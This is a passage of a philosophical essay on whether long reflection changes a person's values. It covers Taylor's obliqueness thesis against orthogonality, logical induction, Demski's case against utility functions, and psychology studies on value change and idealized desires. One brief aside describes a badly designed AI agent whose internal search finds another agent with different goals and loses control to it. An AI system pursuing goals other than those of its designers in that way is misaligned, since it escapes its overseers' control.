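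Not everyone accepts that this pressure leads all the way to a utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the common claim that mathematicians have proved that any agent who does not maximise expected utility must follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The man with circular preferences does badly, but someone may fall short of the ideal in a milder way. She may have no preference between a life as a nun and a life as a sailor, even when one of them comes with an extra £100. She can avoid being exploited by never accepting an option that is plainly worse than one she has already turned down. If that is enough, clever agents need not end up with a utility function. This weakens Taylor's claim that intelligence makes values more orderly in one particular way. It also narrows her exemption, because an agent could then think for a very long time without becoming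 one of the agents she exempts.

### The obliqueness thesis

Bostrom's word "orthogonal" comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. Yudkowsky has defended a stronger claim than Bostrom's, that an intelligent agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal's difficulty requires. The view at the other extreme, which Taylor calls *diagonality* after a phrase of Land's, is that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both views. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. She adds that agents do not generally divide into a value-like part that thinking doesn't change and a belief-like part on which thinkers converge.

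Her main model for this is *logical induction*, a method that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not help with such statements, because it assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they know. But a mathematician may sensibly think it 10% likely that some far-off digit of π is a 7, even though the answer follows from the definition of π.

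Logical induction works like a betting market. Each statement has a share that pays £1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. A growing collection of computer programs trades the shares, while a theorem prover gradually derives the consequences of the axioms and settles bets. At each stage the method sets prices so that, in the long run, no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a program finds an exploitable pattern in the prices, its trades move them until the pattern disappears. The method would be far too slow to use on any real computer, but its prices become more and more consistent and come to agree with whatever the prover establishes.

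The prover can't prove or refute every statement. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, and a machine can check its proofs, then there are some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Two versions of the market can settle on different prices for such an *undecidable* statement, even with unlimited time. Taylor thinks this counts against diagonality, because two reasoners can think forever and still disagree.

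Taylor denies that values can be separated from beliefs, and she gives two reasons why undecidable statements don't provide a way to do it. Under such a division, the prices of undecidable statements would be the value-like part, which the reasoner brings to the process and thinking cannot correct, and all other prices would be ordinary beliefs. Her first reason is that nobody can tell in advance which statements are undecidable. Her second is that the prices of undecidable statements also move as the market goes on, because they have to fit with the others.

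Suppose a share in statement A costs 60p and a share in statement B costs 30p, and both statements are undecidable. Then the prover shows that if A is true, B must be true. A program can now sell a share in A, buy one in B, and keep the 30p difference. If it ever has to pay out on A, it will collect the same amount on B, so it can't lose. Trades like this will push the price of A down or the price of B up until A costs no more than B. The proof rules out the old prices but doesn't determine the new ones. Both shares could end up at 60p, or both at 30p, or anywhere in between.

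Taylor then imagines adding symbols for utility to the market's language, so that there are shares in statements about how good various outcomes are. She expects the prices of these shares to become more consistent and more plausible over time, as other prices in the market do. Two women's views on friendship might develop in a similar way. Each begins with some confidence that a good friend is candid and some that a good friend protects people from hurt. Each then sees that the two conflict in the case of the dull novel. Neither can keep her view unchanged, but one may give up some tact and the other some candour without either making a mistake. This resembles discovery because each woman must respond to reasons and can go wrong. It also resembles a change in the values themselves, because there was no single correct answer for either woman to find.

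The model is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anyone's values work this way. A designer could give a logical inductor a definite utility function, as a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. The inductor's estimates of that number might stay uncertain for a long time and change repeatedly, but they would be estimates of a fixed program's output, so every revision would fit the discovery reading. Values would be oblique in such an agent only if the program never returned an answer for some outcomes, or if the agent had no such program. One of Taylor's readers made a related objection. If a goal depends on an undecidable statement, then how best to pursue it is undecidable too, but Yudkowsky's stronger claim already allows for goals that are hard to compute.

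The case for obliqueness in humans depends mostly on what humans are like, and Taylor thinks they have no such program. She compares the parts of the brain that seem to hold values to Q-learning, a machine learning method that stores a score for each action in each situation. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might have a high score for pressing it. That single number reflects both how much the rat likes food and how reliably the lever delivers it. If the score falls, you can't tell from the number alone whether the rat likes food less or trusts the lever less. A brain that stores many such scores would not contain a separate list of values for thinking to leave alone or to discover. Language complicates this further, because people pick up some values by talking and reading, and then act on them.

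That is a reasonable guess about brains, though Taylor offers only an intuitive argument for it and cites no experiments. A rat's brain may also store more than one number. If it tracks both how good food is and how good pressing the lever is, the rat's preferences and expectations are at least partly separate.

In a later comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor made the point with an example from training agents. If designers reward a program that plays the video game Minecraft only for beating the game, it fails in practice. If they also reward it for exploring and gathering resources, it is much more likely to win, but it then also pursues things other than winning. She concludes that orthogonality holds for "almost no architectures", while allowing that it may hold for some. This is good evidence that some goals are easier than others to build into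 a capable agent. But the program gets its goals from the designers' rewards, not from thinking about what it wants, so the example is very weak evidence about what thinking would do to Gandhi's values.

Nobody has a way to measure how oblique values are. Taylor roughly guessed an angle of three degrees, which would mean that intelligence almost determines values. One of her readers suspected an angle closer to 60 degrees. Taylor admitted that it was unclear what question she was answering.

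### Values without a utility function

Taylor leaves open the possibility that ideally rational agents have a fixed utility function underneath their changing estimates. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that even a perfectly coherent agent need not have one. He argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which an agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe, and its utility function assigns each description a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. If the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must determine which arrangements of particles contain beauty.

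Demski prefers a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed, in which agents assign values directly to events, such as "I go to the Alps this summer". An event can leave almost everything about the universe unspecified, and there need not be any complete descriptions underneath. The values only have to fit together. If events A and B cannot both happen, then:

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

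Suppose a man gives a holiday in the Alps a value of 5. Thinking about the weather, he gives a sunny holiday a value of 10 and a rainy one a value of 2, and puts the chance of sun at 75%. By the formula, the holiday should have a value of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. To make the numbers agree, he could change his view of the holiday, the sun, the rain or the forecast. Someone who believes in an underlying utility function will say that one of these numbers misrepresented it. In Demski's framework there may be no such function, and the man only has to reach consistent numbers.

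Demski also gives an example of a preference that reductive utility rules out. A person gets 10 points if they ever press a certain button and loses 10 if they never do, and they may press it on any day. To calculate the value of a whole history, a computer would check each day for a press. If the person never presses the button, the computer will search forever, because it can never rule out a later press. The person can still evaluate their prospects without that calculation. They need only a probability *p* that they will eventually press the button, which makes their prospects worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points. That is 8 points at *p* = 0.9, and 0 if weeks of delay lower *p* to 0.5.

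Demski goes further and replaces Jeffrey and Bolker's rules with those of logical induction, which let agents revise their estimates of value however they like as long as nobody can easily exploit them. One strange result is that, if waiting had some real benefit, an agent could believe forever that it would one day press the button and never press it. Demski treats this as an unsolved problem. It also shows that a person's evaluations can be perfectly consistent while the person fails at the one thing those evaluations were meant to achieve.

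In a review published with Demski's essay, the reviewer finds his case weak. The reviewer agrees that it is odd to define what people care about in terms of particles, but says Jeffrey and Bolker's framework only hints at a solution, because it does not explain how an agent forms the statements it evaluates or how the agent revises the values it assigns them after an observation. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs preferences like the one about the button, and points to another approach that handles changes in physics while keeping a utility function.

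These are fair complaints about Demski's framework as a finished theory. But for the choice between the two readings, he needs only the weaker claim that a person can evaluate things coherently even if there is no function that the evaluations estimate. He finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, and easier to believe that they have expectations about particular propositions. If so, a defender of the discovery reading can't assume there is a utility function to discover. They might instead say that a person has fixed ways of responding to arguments and experiences, and that the person's values are whatever they would eventually settle on. This would work as long as the person would settle on the same values whatever order the arguments came in.

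### Goals that are hard to reach

Some of Taylor's readers thought she had given up too much. One argued that any coherent utility function that fits a roughly accurate picture of the world should remain open to an arbitrarily intelligent agent, along some path of learning. Taylor had warned that a badly designed agent may contain a process that searches through huge numbers of programs, finds a better-designed agent with other goals, and loses control to it. The reader thought a sufficiently intelligent agent could protect itself, much as an immune system protects a body.

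Even if the reader is right, most of Taylor's argument still holds. There may be a possible mind that is brilliant, cares only about grains of sand and will never change, but this does not mean that a human who thinks for a long time will keep the values they started with.

Another reader asked why an agent with limited powers should have only goals it can work out how to achieve. The reader pointed out that people often want things far beyond them. They sometimes make plans to bring such a goal within reach, and the goal is no less theirs if the plans fail. This is clearly right. A mathematician may spend her life wanting to prove a conjecture and never come close.

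Taylor replied that she instead meant that an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of social animals, and that an animal that cannot do mathematics will not care about the beauty of a proof as mathematicians do. The reader accepted this and observed that it concerns understanding what a goal is, rather than being able to compute how to achieve it. A mathematician can want a proof she will never find, because she knows what would count as one.

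## What happens when people are asked to think about their values?

Since around 1970, psychologists have asked people to rate or rank their values, given them something to think about, and then asked again. The answers often change, as we would expect from Taylor's first step. But people can change their answers on a questionnaire without changing what they care about, and they can return to their old answers later. So it matters what the researchers measured and how long they followed the participants.

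### Asking for reasons

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) suspected that values are usually truisms, beliefs that many people share and rarely question. A person may be sure that equality matters without ever having had to say why. If so, asking for reasons should unsettle the value, because the person will find very little support for it. In the first of three experiments, participants analysed their reasons for particular values, and those values changed.

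The second experiment suggests that spending time on a value between two questionnaires is not enough to change people's answers, because analysing a value no longer changed it when the experimenters supplied participants with support for it. Bardi and Goodwin report in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that many later experiments produced the basic effect, though they rely on Maio's own review. They add that people who already had good support for their values could argue against messages meant to change those values.

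This fits Taylor's view fairly well, since the values that thinking disturbs seem to be those people haven't thought about. It also suggests that someone who has worked out why equality matters to them may go over the reasons again without changing how much they value it. But the second experiment doesn't show that supported values are well-considered, because the experimenters gave participants the supporting arguments. A few ready-made arguments may make a value as stable under further thought as a lifetime of thinking does.

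These experiments measured the values people reported. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, on the grounds that people know their own values. Taylor assumes that people often don't. For example, the man who wanted to ban green shoes would have mistakenly given benevolence a high score and spite a low one.

Maio and Olson's third experiment gives some reason to worry that analysing the reasons for one's values can make one's ratings of them less accurate. Among *high self-monitors*, who tend to adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation, value ratings made after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than ratings made before it. Perhaps these people couldn't think of a good reason for a value, rated it lower, and went on caring about it as before. In that case, their conception of their values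 became less accurate. Whether analysing reasons makes people choose badly is a separate question.

Thinking about reasons can affect conduct too. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) asked some participants to consider their reasons regarding equality and only reminded others of equality. They then sorted participants into groups on a trivial basis, a standard way to test whether people favour their own group. Those who had considered their reasons treated the groups more equally. In a second experiment, people who had considered their reasons regarding helpfulness were more helpful afterwards than people who had only rated how positively they felt about it.

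Both groups were reminded of equality, so the reminder can't explain the first result. Thinking about reasons probably did affect what people did. Gandhi wouldn't have much cause to fear a change of conception unless it could do the same. But most of these participants presumably already held the value they moved towards, like the diner once the animal's death began to matter to him, and nothing here suggests that they gave up a value.

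### Confronting people with a gap

The psychologist Milton Rokeach used a more pointed method, called *value self-confrontation*. According to Brown (1972), in *Attitude Change and Values*, Rokeach told college students who ranked freedom high and equality low that they valued freedom for themselves but not for other people. He added that opponents of civil rights had the widest gap between the two values. This was meant to make the students dissatisfied with themselves and lead them to rank equality higher.

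As with Singer's escalator, consistency alone did not determine which value should change. A student could also have become consistent by caring less about freedom. The comparison with opponents of civil rights made that option unattractive, so the message worked partly by embarrassing students.

In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues asked whether changing one value this way also changes others. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges values in a circle by the motives they serve. Concern for others sits opposite personal success, and openness to new experience sits opposite *conservation*, which covers values such as tradition, obedience and social order.

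In their first experiment, 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, four from each part of the circle. Most then saw a made-up ranking, presented as the average for their fellow students, which put the four values from one part of the circle at the top. They read a flattering account of people who hold those values and wrote their own explanation of why students would favour them. A control group memorised terms from a passage about memory. Everyone then ranked a different set of 16 values, so nobody could copy the ranking they had seen.

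Students who believed that their peers prized loyalty, equality, helpfulness and peace moved other values of that kind, such as honesty and social justice, up by an average of 2.3 places. They moved values of personal success, such as wealth and authority, down by 2.6 places. The control group hardly moved either. Because the ranks from 1 to 16 always add up to the same total, raising some values meant lowering others. The students lowered the success values and left openness and conservation values roughly where they were. If they had spread the drop evenly, each of these three kinds would have fallen by about 0.8 places. The made-up ranking of peers' values had not suggested this pattern, because it placed success values no lower on average than openness and conservation values.

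The pattern held in all four versions of the experiment, so students who heard that their peers prized success moved in the opposite direction. This is a problem for the discovery reading because each student saw a randomly assigned message, and the two messages cannot both have revealed what students like these had valued all along. A defender could still argue that one of the shifts was a temporary mistake, and the experiment can't rule that out because the students gave their second ranking in the same session.

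The students also did not do much thinking. Most just paraphrased the explanation they had read, and they may have gone along with what they took to be popular opinion. In another experiment in the same paper, just reminding people of achievement values made them do better at a puzzle and give less help to the experimenter. Psychologists have since had trouble replicating many experiments that use reminders like this, so the result may not be reliable. Still, when somebody behaves differently after hearing an argument, the argument may have done little more than bring a topic to mind.

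### A class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used receipts from campus restaurants to test whether an ordinary philosophy class affects what students do outside the classroom. Singer, who wrote *The Expanding Circle*, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

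Researchers divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Receipts for 495 of the students showed that the meat group bought less meat.

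This result was open to some obvious doubts. The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were all vegetarians, many students had watched at least part of an optional film with footage of factory farms, and the researchers had not registered their analysis of the receipts in advance. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with 730 students. This time most of the assistants ate meat, only half of the discussion groups saw the film, and they registered their main tests beforehand. For comparison, the researchers used the receipts of students who took none of the classes.

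The table gives the share of larger purchases ($4.99 or more) that contained meat.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meat class, 2020 study | 52% | 45% |
| Charity class, 2020 study | 52% | 52% |
| Meat class with film, 2023 study | 51% | 37% |
| Meat class without film, 2023 study | 50% | 47% |
| No class, 2023 study | 52% | 53% |

The fall without the film could easily be chance. But when the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat fell from 30% to 25% of purchases in that group, which was just statistically significant. Only 113 students in the classes had paid with a card that the researchers could trace, so the second study had about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the first study's. Together, the two studies make it likely that the classes reduced meat purchases, but leave it unclear whether reading and discussion would have done so without the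 film.

The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% across the class, whether or not students saw it. If the film did affect purchases, it may have worked like the survivor's story about war, by giving more weight to something the students already believed.

But the students' values may not have changed. A student who always objected to needless suffering, and who learned from the class how factory farms treat animals, may have changed no more than Hume's man did when he learned that the fruit was bad. The researchers note that the topic was already familiar to most students in southern California, so new facts probably don't explain the whole effect. Social pressure may explain some of it. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.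 The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups, although every group had read the same article. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Students' opinions were also only loosely connected to what they bought. After the class, meat appeared in 20% of the purchases of students who called eating it unethical and in 26% of the purchases of those who did not. The researchers could not confidently identify a single student who had become a vegetarian. The effect of the class may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who followed 215 students at another Californian college for an academic year. After a class on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level. The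 pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and his colleagues from checking whether the effect also faded among their own students.

### Do good arguments do better with time to think?

If reasoning persuades people, a good argument should persuade them more than a bad one, especially when they have time to think. In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported an experiment that seemed to show this. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, and read either a strong or a weak argument that this was not wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among participants who had time to deliberate.

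*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to repeat this experiment with Czech students, both registered in advance and much larger than the original. In one, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes for reflection affected their judgments. In the other, with 717 students, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive than the weak one, and having time to reflect did not increase the difference.

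These failures are weak evidence of what a year of thinking would do, because two minutes is a short time and few moral reactions are as hard to change as disgust at incest. But they remove one of the few pieces of evidence that separated the effect of thinking about an argument from the effect of hearing it.

It is also unclear which way reflection pushes people. In another of their experiments, Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave some people puzzles that reward careful thought before asking them about moral dilemmas. Those people became more willing to accept harm for a better overall result. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a later study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Thinking about the runaway trolley might therefore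 increase or decrease someone's respect for the rule against killing, depending on the kind of thinking they do.

### People who think about ethics for a living

Professional ethicists spend years on questions that the students discussed for 50 minutes. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), a review of this and their other studies, reports that 60% of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

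The review covers 18 measures of moral behaviour, including voting, answering students' emails and leaving rubbish behind at conferences. On 15 of them, there was no statistically significant difference between ethicists and the comparison groups. The two measures of charity gave mixed results. On the remaining measure, ethicists, or at least readers of ethics books, did worse, since libraries were missing 8.5% of the ethics books that were off the shelf and 5.7% of the other philosophy books. Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 of the measures, weighted equally. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

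In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see these findings as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The findings do make it less plausible that a new conception of one's values reliably changes one's conduct. But the researchers compared different people at one time, not the same people before and after they studied ethics. Perhaps those who go into ethics already held strict views, or would have behaved worse without it. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If careful thought leads one ethicist to give away a tenth of her income and convinces another that he owes strangers nothing, their average donation may not change.

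### How much people change over the years

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied people whom nobody had asked to reflect. The same American adults answered the same General Social Survey questions three times, in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. The 183 questions and scales that Kiley and Vaisey analysed cover topics such as abortion, race, free speech and church attendance. Many people's answers varied, but that alone doesn't show that they changed their minds, because they might have misread the question or been in an unusual mood.

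To separate lasting changes from these temporary ones, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from a mixture of the first two:

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ measures how much the second counts relative to the first. If people have settled views and their answers only vary temporarily around them, the second answer predicts the third no better than the first does, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, φ rises towards 1. For 75 of the 183 items, about 40%, there was no evidence that φ was above 0.5. Most estimates of φ were below 0.6.

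One of the questions was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second occasions, and 147 of those gave their second answer again on the third. If all the switches had been temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have done so. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change.

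That figure looks too low. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 37 + 110 = 147 would repeat their second answer, which is what happened. So the better estimate is 37 people, or 1.6%. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change at under 1% of people for most items and at no more than 5% for any. Even if these figures were doubled, lasting change would be uncommon. A different statistical method, applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, gave even stronger evidence that most adults' answers reflect settled dispositions.

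Lasting changes were somewhat more common among people aged 30 or under, at least on certain questions, such as whether other people can be trusted. They were also more common where something external helped maintain them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and the friends are a reason to keep going. This fits Bardi and Goodwin's account of why a single challenge to a value usually has only a temporary effect. On their account, people soon stop thinking about the challenge and return to their old habits of perception, so a lasting change generally requires repeated challenges in the same direction. Occasionally one long discussion may be enough, if the person connects the value to many situations in their own life.

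Other longitudinal studies have found larger changes. Bardi and Goodwin cite two in which MBA students came to care more about personal success and less about other people during their courses. They also mention German adolescents who changed in a similar way over one school year. We can't attribute these changes to reflection, because the students were also spending their days among people who admired success.

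*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports that the evidence for stability comes from panel studies that ran for only a few years, while longer ones show attitudes and values changing after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes some of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. Its abstract still says that studies have converged on low rates of lasting change in adulthood for most attitudes, values and practices.

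### Does thinking generally change people's values?

Taylor could accept this evidence of stability, because her first step concerns what happens when people think, and most people may seldom think about their values. Maio and Olson's hypothesis predicts both results, because values that people never examine should stay the same for years and then change when somebody asks for reasons.

This reply is a little too convenient, because abortion is one of the most argued-over subjects in American life, and some of those 2,259 people must have thought hard about it during the survey. If one in ten did, and half of them changed their answer for good, lasting changes would have come to 5% of the sample, about three times the estimate. Either fewer people thought hard about it, or thinking mostly left their answers unchanged. A yes-or-no question may also miss a good deal, since people can become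 less certain, or come to hold the same view for different reasons, and still give the same answer.

The evidence therefore supports "generally" only in a fairly narrow sense. When people try to justify a value they have never had to defend, they often change how important they say it is to them, at least for the moment. The experiments do not show that most people change their minds when they think about a moral question. In the second meat study, agreement rose by 17 percentage points, so most students may have stayed on the side where they began. There is even less evidence of the change Gandhi feared, in which someone thinks for a long time and permanently stops caring about something that used to guide their conduct.

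To test for that, researchers would have to assign people at random to months of serious reflection and track their behavior for years afterwards. They could also vary the order in which people hear the same arguments, to test whether reflection reveals values people already had or changes them. None of the experiments described above came close to this.

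## By what standard are thought-over values better?

According to Taylor's second step, if long reflection did permanently change what someone cared about, the new values would be better than the old ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Reading it would be a disaster by her present values, but afterwards she would be glad she had read it and would consider her former altruism naive.

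She can predict both verdicts before she opens the book, so she can't learn from either one whether the novel would give her insight or brainwash her. She needs a standard other than the altruist's or the egoist's own opinion. She might ask which of them would be better informed, whose values would stand up to scrutiny, or whose values would fit together better. She might also ask which of them would be right, if there are facts about what people should value.

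### Better information

In the 1980s, the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. If he knew all about his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. In a 1989 paper on dispositional theories of value, David Lewis proposed that, roughly, something is a value if people would want to desire it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also required a fully rational person's desires to be coherent, and argued that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in a given situation.

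For Railton and Smith, the informed self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. Smith gives the example of a squash player who has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent. A calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the furious player, who might throw a punch if he got close, to leave the court.

The adviser's own values may therefore differ from the values he would recommend. A fully informed Gandhi might always know when killing was wrong, and so not need a horror of killing. He could still want the ordinary Gandhi, who makes mistakes, to keep that horror.

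These theories support Taylor's second step to the extent that thinking gives people a more accurate idea of what they care about. The opponent of green shoes, for example, was better informed after he read the printout. But learning a little more doesn't necessarily bring someone closer to what they would want if fully informed, because a few true facts can mislead.

### Why should informed desires count for more?

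*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) raises a problem for philosophers who hold that people's attitudes make things valuable. People put a fresh battery in a watch because they want to know the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, correcting a person's desires would make sense if they had to match an independent right answer about what is good for that person. These philosophers deny that there is one, so it is hard to see why anyone should correct the desires before letting them determine what is good.

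Philosophers who base value on informed desires could reply that these desires give more plausible results. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Enoch answers that one could rig many theories to give plausible results, so a theory needs other support. Defenders of informed desires could add that people try to picture an option vividly before deciding whether they want it. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume that value is independent of them and that they might get it wrong. He accepts that his objection does not defeat a philosopher who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

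Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a better reason to prefer informed desires. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. They have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. These steps give her an accurate impression of each flavour, so that she chooses between the ice creams as they really taste. The researchers don't need any opinion about which flavour ought to win. Sobel thinks that idealisation has the same purpose. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and she would not want the real one if she had an accurate idea of it.

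Enoch was not persuaded, and titled his rejoinder *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's reason seems good as far as it goes. In the marriage case, it also removes the problem of who should judge, because the woman's old and new values would agree that she was making a mistake. They may agree because she wanted a happy marriage all along, in which case a follower of Hume would say that none of her values changed.

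An altruist and an egoist could have equally accurate ideas of what it is like to help a stranger and still care about it to different degrees. Carlsmith argues that followers of Hume should have expected this, because if knowing some of the facts can't settle what people should want for its own sake, it is hard to see how knowing the rest would.

### Can one person know what every life is like?

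Sobel accepts that his defence works only so far as the informed self can accurately forecast each option. Between 1988 and 1995, he and three other philosophers, Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb, had each doubted that it could. Sobel's example was a first kiss. A woman who wanted to compare all the first kisses she might have had would need to know what each was like. But after experiencing several, she could no longer find out what a kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

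One could imagine wiping her memory before each kiss and restoring all the memories at the end. She would then judge as someone who remembers a thousand first kisses, and she might be too jaded to see what was good about any of them. Rosati worried that taking in so much information changes the person. Someone who learned exactly what it is like to be a nun might then be unable to see the appeal of a sailor's life, while someone who learned about the sailor's life first might find the convent stifling.

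Carlsmith pictures a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The being says this is "kind of like happiness", though not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has found something precious or simply become an alien. He also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. It would be strange to let the answer decide how to treat the ant, and he finds it hard to say why humans should be different.

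These problems are serious for anyone who defines a person's good by fully comparing all the lives that person could lead, but they matter much less to someone choosing between two jobs, who can try one and talk to people who do the other. People can therefore use better information to tell that some changes in their values are improvements, even if no one could use it to rank every value a person might hold.

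### Surviving scrutiny

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard observed that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. She argued that a desire gives someone a reason only if they can endorse acting on it after reflection. What they can endorse depends on how they think of themselves, perhaps as a parent, a friend or a citizen.

Korsgaard finds a version of this test in Hume. Hume thought that moral feelings come from sympathy, and that people who learn this approve of sympathy, so they keep their moral feelings. The man who dislikes green shoes loses his dislike when he learns that it came from bitterness, because he disapproves of that bitterness. This seems a natural way to explain why he is better off without the dislike.

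The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a member of the Mafia could pass the test. The man thinks of himself as someone who keeps a code of honour, the code requires him to do something hideous, and after reflection he wholeheartedly endorses doing it. Korsgaard replied that he has not reflected far enough. She argues that his code matters to him only because he is a human being who needs some identity of this kind to have reasons at all. If he sees this, he must value his own humanity, and she argues that he must then value other people's too. Even if he must value his own humanity, it isn't obvious why it would be a mistake for him to keep caring about himself and not about his victims.

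New values also pass this test too easily. Carlsmith points out that if he were brainwashed into wanting only to make paperclips, he would probably endorse the brainwashing afterwards, because it led him to pursue paperclips. Similarly, the reader who becomes an egoist would endorse having read the novel.

One could also require that the earlier self approve of the change. The altruist would then be right not to count her conversion as an improvement. But a man who despises foreigners could also reject a change that came from getting to know some, so this requirement protects prejudice as well as kindness.

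Another possible test is how people were persuaded. An orator who could convince people of anything is a poor guide, whatever he convinces them of. But people often come to love their home town in much the same way. They would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few would call this brainwashing. The novel passes this test anyway, because its content is what persuades people.

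### Coherence

Taylor's own reasons mostly concern coherence, which she thinks people can reach only by thinking. Coherence is another way that new values can be better by the standard of the old ones. For example, the woman who settled on candour could finally decide what to tell her friend about the dull manuscript, so she had gained something even by the value she started with.

But there is usually more than one way to become coherent. The traveller who lost money by trading tickets in a circle can protect himself by reversing any one of his three preferences:

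| Preference he reverses | His new ranking |
|---|---|
| Lisbon over Rome | Rome, Oslo, Lisbon |
| Rome over Oslo | Oslo, Lisbon, Rome |
| Oslo over Lisbon | Lisbon, Rome, Oslo |

Each ranking stops him from losing money in this way, so his wish to avoid the loss gives him no reason to adopt one over another. A person could also be perfectly coherent and want only to cause as much suffering as possible.

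Someone might choose the simplest of several coherent sets of values, as scientists often do with theories. Carlsmith doubts the comparison. If simplicity is a good guide in science, that may be because the truth there is often simple. Without an independent truth about values, people need another reason to prefer simpler sets. Carlsmith also questions why someone should give up a value they cherish for the sake of consistency, when consistency could be just one more thing they care about.

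In a later essay on why people should still be interested in ethics if there are no objective values, Carlsmith considers two answers close to Taylor's. People may simply prefer to be systematic, or they may want to avoid losses like the traveller's. He thinks both may play a role but don't fully capture what he finds alive in ethics. Coherence does seem to be an advantage, because people with coherent values can pursue them more effectively, but whether that is an improvement depends on what those values are.

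### When the order of the arguments matters

Suppose a nurse wonders whether to spend her savings on her brother's debts or on medicine for strangers abroad. Her view lies on a scale from 0 (family always comes first) to 10 (strangers count as much as family). She starts at 5 and then considers two well-known arguments.

Peter Singer argued that anyone would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, and that a child's distance makes no moral difference. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, and who first asks whether morality allows him to favour his wife. Williams thought a man who needs to ask has already gone wrong.

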